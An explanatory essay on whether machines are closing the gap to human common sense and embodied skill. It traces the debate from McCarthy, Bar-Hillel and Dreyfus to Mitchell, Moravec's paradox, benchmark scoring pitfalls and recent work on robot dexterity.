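# Will Machines Keep Closing the Gap to Human Common Sense?

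## What common sense and embodied skill mean, and how machines are tested for them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, space, time and people that nearly all adults share. Embodied skill means the ability to perceive, move and handle things in the physical world. Machines have tended to do worse at both than at chess or algebra, which people find harder. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that past gains in AI give no reason to expect machines to match people at either. Others point to tests that models failed two years ago and now pass. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to loose wording, because "common sense", the "gap" between machines and people, and "no reason to expect" can each mean several things.

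### Three things called common sense

*Machine Common Sense*, a research programme outline from DARPA, the United States military's research agency, gives a common working definition. Borrowing from Wikipedia, it defines common sense as a basic ability, expected of nearly everybody without debate, to perceive, understand and judge things. DARPA says this ability draws on a rough grasp of how the physical world works ("intuitive physics"), a rough grasp of why people act as they do ("intuitive psychology"), and the facts an average adult knows. This list sorts common sense by subject, but sorting it by what a person has to do is more useful for judging machines.

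The simplest part of common sense is knowing everyday facts, such as that a dropped glass breaks or that lemons are sour, but even here it is hard to say which facts count. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such facts from "referenced knowledge", the kind people look up or learn at school. The two features that best distinguished them were whether people can learn the fact from their own experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief. The fact that electrons are smaller than mesons has neither feature, yet it appears as an item in CommonsenseQA 2.0, a well-known test. They estimate that about 56% of that test's items, and about 27% of those in its predecessor, CommonsenseQA, require referenced knowledge, give or take roughly ten percentage points.

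Inferring something from facts in a new situation is different from recalling the facts. Davis and Marcus (2015) asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Hardly anyone has memorised the answer. People work it out, without noticing, from what they know about pins, carrots and sharp things. But once the question and its answer have been published, a model trained on that page may recall the answer instead of inferring it.

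People also have practical know-how that they cannot put into words. Philosophers call this knowledge-how, as in knowing how to walk or make a pie, and contrast it with knowledge-that, the knowledge of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Gilbert Ryle's work of 1949 have held that knowing how to do something is more than knowing the right facts about it. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor writes that programmers cannot write down rules that people apply tacitly and do not understand, so engineers build machines that infer the rules from human examples.

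Embodied skill overlaps with this know-how. Carrying a full cup across a room and feeling that a jar lid is about to loosen are examples of both. But some know-how, such as sensing when a joke has gone far enough, has little to do with the body. Other skills, such as playing the violin or welding a pipe, are embodied but aren't common sense, because few adults have them.

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to apply ordinary knowledge from experience effectively, in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. A machine might therefore do well in a quiz that asks whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear and still lack common sense. They argue that people get through much of the day on routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts it. People then look for a quick explanation or a plausible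 next step, and turn to slower analysis only if that fails. This complicates testing, because a written question already signals that something needs thought, whereas in a kitchen or on a road the machine has to detect that for itself.

How widely people share this knowledge is debatable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that common sense varies with geography and cultural history, and that a test which ignores this variation presents one worldview as universal. Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguished eight concepts of common sense, with roots going back to Aristotle. The objection about cultural variation is stronger for manners than for physical events, because countries differ on whether guests should take off their shoes but not on what happens to a shoe when someone drops it.

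### Where the problem came from

In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1960) complained that programs could already solve problems that take high intelligence in people, while nobody had managed to program verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. He had presented the paper in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report he and Minsky wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would have common sense if it deduced for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. From about sixteen premises, such as that the car is at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can drive within a county, the program should conclude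 that the man must walk to the car and then drive. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, asked how a machine with many millions of facts in memory would pick out the few relevant ones, and why the man shouldn't take a taxi or cancel his flight. McCarthy answered that the small example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that once they were solved there, it would be easy to increase the complexity.

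Three decades later, in *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) described what is now called Moravec's paradox. It is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he recalled how research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

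### Three meanings of the gap

When people say that machines are closing the gap to human common sense, they usually mean average performance, comparing a machine's score on some test with the score of a sample of people. A second meaning concerns how bad a machine's rare mistakes are, and whether a person would ever make them. Brachman and Levesque use "brittleness" to describe how a capable system can produce something absurd when a case falls just outside what it handles well, with the self-driving car as their main example. The third meaning is reliability in daily use, which depends on how long a machine can work among ordinary people before someone has to step in.

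These measures can give different results. Suppose a firm builds a kitchen robot and gives its language model a written test of 1,000 questions about kitchens. A sample of adults averages 92% and the model gets 95%, so by the first measure no gap remains. The robot then does 40 small jobs a day in a family's home. If it gets each job right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any mistake is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%, so the family would find something wrong on about six days out of seven.

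The adults in the sample scored lower than the model, yet they do not spoil three jobs a day at home. Many of their test errors came from hurrying or misreading a question, and a person who picks up the wrong pan in a kitchen notices and puts it back. The robot's errors may also be of a different kind. If one of them is putting a plastic bowl on a lit hob, the second gap is also large, even if that error is rare.

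By the same arithmetic, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.94% per job to have an even chance of getting through a 30-day month (1,200 jobs) without a mistake. Its error rate would have to fall to roughly one eighty-seventh of what it was. The written test could not confirm that improvement, because a model with the lower error rate would make, on average, fewer than one error in 1,000 questions, and the firm could not distinguish it from a model that was several times worse. Real mistakes also cluster, so a robot might do well in most homes but fail every day in a house with glass worktops.

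Conversely, a machine that asks for help whenever it is unsure may avoid every serious blunder but still score poorly on average.

### How the tests are scored

Many written tests of common sense are multiple-choice. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper presenting a new reasoning test, lists several, including CommonsenseQA, which has about 12,000 questions, and PIQA, which has 21,000 about everyday actions and the shape, material and use of objects. It also names recurring faults in such tests: the multiple-choice format, the leakage of test items into training data, and the lack of consistent human baselines.

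A human baseline is the score that a sample of people gets on the test given to the machine. It depends on who took part, how carefully they worked and how the researchers combined their answers. Suppose three people each get 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, with independent mistakes. Their average score is 85%, but if the researchers take the majority answer on each question, the baseline rises to about 94%. A model that scores 90% would beat the first baseline but not the second, and the researchers may report which method they used only in an appendix.

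The simplest measure of a machine's performance is pass@1, the share of items it answers correctly on a single try. Some researchers allow more tries and count an item as solved if any one of them succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent try will solve about 83% of the items within five tries. Allowing several tries may be fair for a mathematical proof, which a checker can verify afterwards, but it is a poor measure for a robot holding a glass, which gets only one try. A stricter measure is the consistency score. Researchers group related items, such as versions of the same question with one detail changed, and count a group only if the model gets every required answer right. A model that is right 90% of the time on each item would pass about 66% of groups of four if its errors were independent.

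Researchers usually report a success rate for robots and for software agents that carry out tasks over many steps. This is the share of trials in which the machine completed the task. A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate. Eighteen successes in twenty trials is 90%, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval).

Many tests also give partial credit, which is points for completing part of a task. Suppose a robot must find a cup, fill it, carry it to the table and hand it over. It might manage the first three steps every time but always drop the cup at the fourth, which would earn it 75% in partial credit with a success rate of zero. McCarthy's paper gives a good reason for scoring this way, which is that decisive successes and failures on difficult problems are too rare to learn from. Partial credit can register improvement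 long before a machine completes any task, so a rising score does not mean that the robot would be useful in a home.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. A model may do far better when it can keep notes, or run a calculation and check the result. When a score rises between two reports, readers need to know whether the model or the harness changed.

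Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems all score near the top. Their scores can then no longer be used to rank them, and the questions they still miss may be mostly ones with faulty answer keys. Saturation shows that machines have mastered those items under those conditions. Researchers then write a harder test, on which scores start low again, so a reader who follows only the headlines will see machines alternately succeed and fail.

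Researchers can test embodied skill in simulation or in physical trials. In a simulator, they can run thousands of attempts overnight, reset the room automatically and give every competitor exactly the same conditions. But the simulator's developers decide how friction, cloth and spilled water behave, and their models are simplified. Physical trials use real materials, but somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, so trials are few and hard to repeat elsewhere. Robotics researchers call the drop in performance from simulation to physical trials the sim-to-real gap.

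### The claim in dispute

The usual sceptical claim is that past gains in AI give no reason to expect machines to reach human common sense or embodied skill. This can mean only that past gains are uninformative about further progress, or, more strongly, that some obstacle gives us reason to expect no further progress.

Probabilities can express the difference between the two readings. Let P(H) be the probability that someone gives to machines reaching the human level by a certain date before looking at the record of gains, and P(H|R) the probability after looking. On the weaker reading, P(H|R) = P(H). This doesn't fix the value of either probability, so a person could accept it and still think success likely on other grounds, such as the money and talent going into the work. On the stronger reading, P(H|R) is close to zero.

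The two readings need different evidence. To defend the weaker one, someone would show that records of this kind have been a poor basis for prediction, for instance because systems that improved on one test did no better on fresh ones. Evidence against it would be that people who extrapolated from the record in advance were right more often than people who ignored it. Defending the stronger reading requires naming an obstacle and giving reasons to think that more data, more computing power or a better design will not remove it. A single machine that gets past the obstacle would refute this reading. Years of flat scores support it only if people were trying hard to raise them during that time.

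In 1958, Bar-Hillel moved within a few sentences from a remark about the evidence at the time to one about all possible programs. He first said he did not see the "slightest reason to believe" that machines at present should be able to find the relevant premises for an argument, a task people find troublesome. He then doubted that there could be a program that sorts all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem.

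"Progress" can also mean either the next improvement or reaching the final goal, and predicting one is different from predicting the other. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) objected to predictions of ultimate success, and one can share his objection while still expecting next year's scores to be higher.

Finally, some sceptics are pessimistic about a method rather than about machines in general. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay about the systems of 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the hope that reliable common sense will "emerge" from large collections of text and video. They expected the field to mature once researchers directly tackled reasoning about objects in space and time. If a robot with a purpose-built model of physical objects ran a household well, that would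 be evidence against anyone who thinks machines cannot do it, but Marcus and Davis could take it as support for their view.

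## The argument that past progress gives no reason to expect more

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been attacking AI research since the 1960s, gave the sceptical claim its best-known form. He presented it at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and published it the next year as his paper on first-step fallacies. The conference's organiser, Müller (2011), in *Report for “The Reasoner”*, summed up the fallacy as the belief that, because the first step succeeded, all the later steps are straight ahead and feasible. Dreyfus compared this to a man who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

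### The argument as premises

Dreyfus's reasoning comes to this:

1. Early success is evidence of final success only if both lie on one continuum, so that more of the same work leads from one to the other.
2. AI researchers assumed such a continuum, and the problem of common sense broke it.
3. Nobody has since shown a way past the break.
4. Therefore the gains so far do not count as progress towards human-level AI, and they give no reason to expect it.

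The argument needs the claim that the break is still open, because an obstacle that somebody later removed would not support the conclusion. Dreyfus stated the conclusion strongly, saying he saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. That is still weaker than saying that AI is impossible. He did say that the researchers of the 1960s had condemned their project to failure, but he was judging one method, that of turning rationalist philosophy into programs made of features, rules and representations.

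### Machine translation, the original case

Dreyfus credited the idea of the fallacy to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who had questioned McCarthy at Teddington. Bar-Hillel had seen the early success of machine translation at first hand. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that by 1952 researchers had worked out by hand what a program would produce if it simply looked up each Russian word in a dictionary. An English reader who knew the subject could, with effort, usually make good sense of the output. Two years later, in a public demonstration called the Georgetown-IBM experiment, a computer translated 60 Russian sentences at a rate of one every six to seven seconds, according to Asia Times. Bar-Hillel thought the demonstration proved nothing to experts, but the Soviet Union and then other countries started their own programmes. Centrone, Perini Brogi and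 Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, cite his recollection that he was probably the only person working on the subject full-time in June 1952, and that by 1958 there were about 250.

By 1959, Bar-Hillel had decided that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he argued this with a story about a boy named John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except through an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

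His colleagues asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called chimerical because there is no end to what people know. Someone who knows a room holds eight chairs also knows it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances as a person.

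Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misleads people. Suppose each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible English renderings. That gives 2 to the 20th power, or about a million, versions of the sentence. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3 to the 4th power, or 81, versions remain. The four remaining words are the hard ones, so the drop from a million to 81 makes the job look closer to done than it is. He called this an example of the "80 per cent fallacy", a phrase he took from earlier writers on translation. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to be impossible with any amount of effort. This is the 1959 paper's nearest equivalent to the "first-step fallacy", a term it does not use.

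A real improvement can also be irrelevant to the goal. Bar-Hillel imagined a machine that translated a page in a minute, for the same fee as a person who took two hours. If a hundred scientists each needed twelve minutes to read the machine's version instead of six for the person's, they would lose ten hours in total to save the translator two. Making the machine faster would hardly help, because the readers' time depended on the quality of the translation.

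Masterman (1959) answered Bar-Hillel's sentence within the year, collecting three of his examples and looking for what they had in common. She aimed only for "reasonably idiomatic" translation, not high-quality translation. But Bar-Hillel's view held up well as a practical forecast. More than thirty years later, Macklovitch (1996) largely endorsed it in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*.

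### Why Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle

Dreyfus extended the point from translation to intelligence in general. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he named three human abilities that he thought digital computer programs lacked. They were fringe consciousness (a dim awareness of what lies outside the focus of attention), telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that engineers could program only the two that do not require these abilities.

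All three have to do with relevance. Suppose a woman is cooking when the phone rings, it starts to rain and she smells something burning. Usually the smell matters most, but not if she has just blown out a candle, and the rain matters more if the baby is asleep in the garden. A programmer could write a rule for each case, but each rule has exceptions, so the program needs more rules to decide when an exception applies, and those have exceptions too. The list of rules comes to an end in a closed setting such as chess, because the rules of the game fix what can matter, but a kitchen has no such limits, so the list there never ends.

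Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a neutral list of facts. They have bodies that tire and get hurt, and they care how things turn out, so some features of a situation stand out before any reasoning begins. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus was drawing on phenomenology, a tradition in philosophy that starts from first-person experience, and especially on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. They wrote about perception and action without computers in mind, but Dreyfus derived specific conclusions about AI from their work.

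Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could write down a theory of everyday physics, because there might not be one. *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986) quotes a passage in which he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, suggest that a child who has played with liquids and solids for years may simply have learned a stock of typical cases and how to respond to them. There might be no theory simpler than the list of cases, and the list would be useless to anyone who could not see which case a new situation resembled.

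In Dreyfus's account, progress stalled around 1970. Programs had done well in "micro-worlds", small artificial settings such as a table of blocks, and researchers expected to extend and combine them. But when they tried to write programs that understood children's stories, they found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old.

### Mitchell's restatement

Some fifty years later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument and applied it to systems that learn from data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. As examples, Mitchell cited press and company statements that called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards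 something general. She quoted Dreyfus's description of researchers who believe they are "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", and Stuart Dreyfus's analogy that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Mitchell's conclusion is milder than Dreyfus's. She called it a matter of debate whether larger networks and more data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. She also gave a reason for doubt specific to learned systems, known as shortcut learning. A network learns a statistical association that gives the right answer on its training data but has little to do with what its builders wanted it to learn, so it fails where the association does not hold. By 2021 the best systems had beaten the human scores on well-known tests of reading and language understanding, but Mitchell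 argued that the tests covered only a narrow part of the abilities they were named for and that systems could score well on many of them by using shortcuts.

Ngo (2021), in a forum thread on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, accepted part of this argument. He thought people underestimate the distance between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. That ability is useful for almost any task, so it should carry more weight as evidence than narrow skill at chess, which does not help a program with anything else.

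### Whether early success counts for nothing

The premise about the continuum holds for the monkey. Monkeys would climb trees just as well whether or not trees led to the moon, so the climb is no evidence about whether they do. In general, early success is evidence that a path leads to the goal only to the extent that such success is more likely on a path that does than on one that stops short.

Suppose someone gives a method a 20% chance of eventually reaching human-level common sense. Suppose also that 90% of the methods that will reach it show early success, as do 60% of the methods that will stall. Early success then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 20% to about 27%. This is far less than the confidence Dreyfus was attacking, but it is some reason to expect more progress. Early success would give no reason only if both kinds of method showed it equally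 often.

Dreyfus could not easily claim that early successes give no reason to expect more. Papert (1968) pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus used the field's alleged stagnation to support his view that some intelligent activity is beyond programming. But if early failure would have lowered the chance of final success, early success must raise it, because the chance beforehand is a weighted average of the chances after each result. How far it rises depends on how surprising the success was. An expected success on a task chosen because it looked easy raises it very little. Most early AI demonstrations were of that sort, so Dreyfus was nearly right about them.

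For the same reason, past disappointments are limited evidence about future progress. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books thought the boasts and failures it recounted were "of decreasing relevance to assessing prospects", because researchers had since changed their approach.

### Papert's attack and McCarthy's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked at MIT on the kind of research that Dreyfus criticised, said he objected to Dreyfus's reasoning, not his conclusions. His main complaint was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would need to find an item in a long list, as if it could only check the items one at a time. Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some play it to some degree. A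 chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Papert further objected that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

These objections have held up well, especially the one about capacity, but Papert's own account of the field has aged less well. He said the field was not stagnating and that anyone could see steady progress by watching what machines did. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors solve specialised problems, which an outsider may mistake for stagnation. Yet Mitchell recounts that within about five years official reports in Britain and the United States had judged the field's prospects very poor, and funding fell sharply. Papert had asked Dreyfus how to measure progress, but his own answer, to watch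 the machines perform, was open to the objection about hills and the sky.

McCarthy granted in 1986 that the problem of commonsense knowledge was unsolved, but said this did not prove it unsolvable. Science takes a long time, and researchers had formulated the problem only in the 1950s. One important tool, non-monotonic reasoning (inference in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion), had arrived in the late 1970s. This is a good answer to anyone who says that machines can never have common sense, but it does not rebut the weaker claim that the gains up to 1986 were no reason to expect success. McCarthy had always thought the problem hard, and may not have wanted to dispute that claim.

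Dreyfus held that people recognise a similarity between two images directly, without comparing lists of features. McCarthy replied that people observe very little of what their brains do, so the fact that they notice no intermediate steps does not prove that there are none. Papert had already made the same point, noting that nobody who looks at a clear blue sky sees any sign of the mosaic of cells in the retina. McCarthy also thought that practised responses could not explain how people combine information from different sources. For example, no single learned response contains Sherlock Holmes's conclusion that the trainer had stolen the horse, which he inferred from knowing that the dog had not barked and that the trainer was its master.

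### Whether the argument applies to systems that learn

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel argued against people who wrote knowledge into programs by hand. Engineers now train language models on large amounts of text, without writing rules for facts such as the size of toy boxes.

Centrone and colleagues argue that this partly meets Dreyfus's challenge. Their example is "He saw her duck", followed by a sentence saying she was afraid of being hit by a football. A program with hand-written rules may well translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system trained on English and French novels would choose the French verb for ducking, because it is much more likely to appear near the word "football". The probabilities they give, 0.9 against 0.1, are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. They conclude only that, judged by the systems' output, training on vast amounts of text gives at least a rough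 substitute for grasping a problem as a whole.

The same goes for the box in the pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, since the story about John does not give the sizes of boxes and pens. He was right about the story, but other texts do contain that information, scattered over millions of sentences, and a machine can learn it from them without anyone compiling the encyclopedia. He mentioned learning machines in 1962 only to call such hopes premature at best. His own example has been in print too long to be a fair test, but language models now routinely handle other sentences of this kind, which is enough to refute his claim that no imaginable program could.

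Dreyfus had left more room for progress. In his 1965 report, he wrote that real advances would have to await an entirely different sort of computer, of which the only existing prototype was the brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished a school of AI built on logic, the heir of rationalist philosophy, from one built on statistics, whose members saw it as an idealised kind of brain science. Hubert Dreyfus thought philosophy had doomed the logic-based school. A trained network, which has absorbed many examples and is sensitive to resemblance, is closer to the brothers' picture of the child playing with water than to anything McCarthy proposed.

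There is still a good case that the argument applies to neural networks. A network learns which features mattered in its training data, but other features may matter in an open situation. On this view, engineers have made the problem of relevance less frequent by covering many situations, but they have not solved it, and it will recur wherever the data are sparse. Mitchell compared the networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat that takes in data without acting on the world. Such a system has nothing at stake in an everyday setting such as a kitchen. If Dreyfus was right that things are relevant to people because people have concerns and a body, training on more text will not give the system either one.

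The regress of rules is therefore an objection to hand-written programs, and it does not apply when nobody writes the rules. The remaining claim is about how learned systems behave in situations unlike their training, which experiments can test. The claim that a machine needs a body and concerns of its own can also be tested. It looks weaker for questions put in words than for physical work, because systems without bodies have handled such questions much better than Dreyfus expected.

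### Trends and mechanisms

Even a correct version of the argument defeats only forecasts that extend a trend without explaining it. Someone who says that scores will reach the human level because they have risen every year has given no reason to expect the rise to continue. But the argument is a poor reply to someone who knows what produced the gains and can show that the same cause can still reduce the remaining errors.

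Suppose a robot's failures with unfamiliar cups have fallen by a fifth with each of six doublings in the number of different cups used in training. Its developers have some reason to expect a seventh doubling to help, particularly if they have checked that the failures come from unfamiliar shapes. But the trend gives them no reason to expect the robot to cope with a child who grabs the cup, because training with more cups doesn't prepare it for that.

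Papert and Dreyfus had a similar dispute over table tennis. Dreyfus had thought it unreasonable to hope that a digital computer could steer a robot arm quickly enough for the game. Papert replied that engineers routinely calculate whether an arm can move fast and precisely enough to hit a ball in flight, and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had no bearing on the question. Such a calculation justifies a forecast even if nobody has yet built an arm that plays.

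But a real mechanism may have no connection with the goal. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought steadily faster chips had kept researchers believing they were making progress when perhaps they weren't. She also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that the largest networks had a few orders of magnitude fewer connections than the brain and that the hardware people would fix that. Hinton had good reason to expect bigger networks, but growth in hardware could not show whether they would understand documents as people do.

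### What would count against the argument

The claim that gains are not progress is informative about machines only if some result could count against it. In 1968, Papert asked how much progress would refute the charge of stagnation, and complained that Dreyfus did not address the question. Mitchell lists the similar question of how to assess actual progress towards general AI as still open. Bar-Hillel did better than either, because he named a sentence and defied anyone to write a program that could deal with it.

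Two kinds of result would count against the argument as it stands today. The first is a system that does well for months in ordinary, changing surroundings that its builders did not prepare it for, which is where Dreyfus located the obstacle. The second, which would come earlier but be weaker evidence, is that systems that improve on one test of common sense also improve about as much on new tests that other people write afterwards. The gains would then be general enough to look like movement along a continuum.

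Defenders of AI have long complained that critics redefine the goal after each success, so that no number of successes could satisfy them. This is usually called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an odd paradox, in which a problem stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. A popular version defines AI as whatever nobody has done yet. The standard example is chess, which people treated as a mark of intelligence for decades. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had only searched through a vast number of moves.

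The critics answer that the standard stayed the same and people dropped a poor way of measuring it. Among people, skill at chess goes with other mental abilities, so it seemed a reasonable sign of intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill without the other abilities, so it no longer made sense to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines.

Which side is right depends on what a particular critic said beforehand. A critic who never thought chess required common sense has nothing to retract when a machine wins. Bar-Hillel would have to retract his claim that no imaginable program could use everyday knowledge to choose between two meanings of a word, because programs now do so. Critics who accept this can still argue that machines lack common sense in kitchens and on roads, provided they say in advance what a machine would have to do there to show it.

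## Why physical skill might lag: evolution, touch and data

Researchers have offered four reasons why physical work, such as cooking, might be harder for machines than written tests about it. Evolution has had far longer to improve bodily skill than reasoning, robots have little sense of touch, there are few recordings of robots at work for them to learn from, and language models have never learned how the physical world behaves.

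### Skills that evolution had longer to improve

Moravec attributed his paradox to the age of the skills. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The old skills seem easy because they work so well that people use them without noticing, while reasoning seems hard because people are still bad at it. According to *The Universal Robot*, a computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places in 1989. The longest calculation by hand had taken William Shanks several years and reached 707 digits, but the digits after the 527th were wrong.

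Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated how much computing the old skills take. The human retina detects edges and motion in about a million regions of an image, ten times a second. A program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Scaling up by the weight of nervous tissue, he put the whole brain at almost 100 million MIPS, an extrapolation he called risky. From 1960 to 1990, robot researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS, enough for logic puzzles but a thousandth of what matching the retina takes. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought.

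This explanation is useful for forecasting only if it shows which tasks machines will master next, and Moravec got the order wrong when he tried to predict it. He expected that by about 2010 there might be robots with lizard-like minds that people could program for almost any simple chore. Mouse-like robots that learn from experience would follow, then monkey-like ones that rehearse in simulation, and finally robots capable of human-like abstraction. Instead, language models were writing software before there was a robot that could do almost any simple chore. Moravec expected abstract reasoning about the world to come last because he assumed it had to be built on perception and movement. Others accept the same evolutionary explanation but expect reasoning to come first.

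Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offered a version that does name tasks. He put the brain's computing power at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, about the same as one H100, a widely used AI chip, so a shortage of hardware no longer explains the lag. He thought the brain must learn more efficiently than AI does. By his figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, so genes can specify only the brain's general design and how it learns, not each connection. Evolution would have improved that learning most for skills that are old and valuable for survival.

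Erdil therefore expected machines to master a task early if natural selection had done little to shape human ability at it and if they could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. A wide gap between the average person and the best is one sign that selection has been weak. In December 2024 he put software engineering, writing novels and the abstract parts of mathematical research among the early tasks, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons among the late ones. Events since then fit his forecast, but language models were already improving quickly at code and mathematics, so it was a fairly safe one. The forecast could also succeed because of the availability of data alone, even if evolution had nothing to do with it.

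In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and rate how hard each is for people and for machines. But researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them, and ignore those that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, there would be no relationship between how hard tasks are for people and for machines. But if researchers dropped 20 of the 25 that are easy for both and 20 of the 25 that are hard for both, 50 of the remaining 60 tasks would fit the paradox.

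That is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that washing a cup is harder for machines than describing how to do it. Narayanan's example of computer vision is a stronger objection to the evolutionary explanation, because it shows that machines can learn an old skill if there are plenty of data. People cited object recognition as a case of the paradox until 2012 or 2013, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at it. Sight is very old and natural selection has shaped it heavily, yet machines learned to recognise objects once they had enough computing power and enough labelled photographs.

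### Touch

Nobody has an equivalent collection of recordings for touch. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them. Speech recognition, for example, starts with signal processing that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Engineers have no such tradition of recording and replaying touch. Yet the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had turned to training their robots on video of people doing everyday tasks.

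Such video leaves out what the hand senses. Brooks writes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types differ in how fast they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force.

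Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long. She eventually lit one, so her eyes and the remaining feeling in her hand could make up for numb fingertips, though more slowly. But she had learned to handle small objects with full sensation, whereas a robot that learns only from video would have to acquire the skill without touch.

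Brooks also doubted that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Researchers usually train a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement. He thought people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The best reply is that a camera can partly replace touch. A camera close to the fingers shows how far a sponge dents or a sleeve stretches, and a network can learn from this roughly how hard the hand is pressing. Robots without force sensing have since done several of the household challenge tasks that Brooks mentioned. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a robot with many-jointed hands and three colour cameras, one on its head and one on the inside of each wrist, facing the palm. They trained its controller on 20,854 hours of video of people using their hands, then on about 50 hours of closely matched human recordings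 and 4 hours of robot recordings. They then taught it each task with up to 100 demonstrations, in which a person controlled the robot remotely. The tasks included separating one card from a tight deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The earlier training improved the average success rate by 54% over the same kind of model without it.

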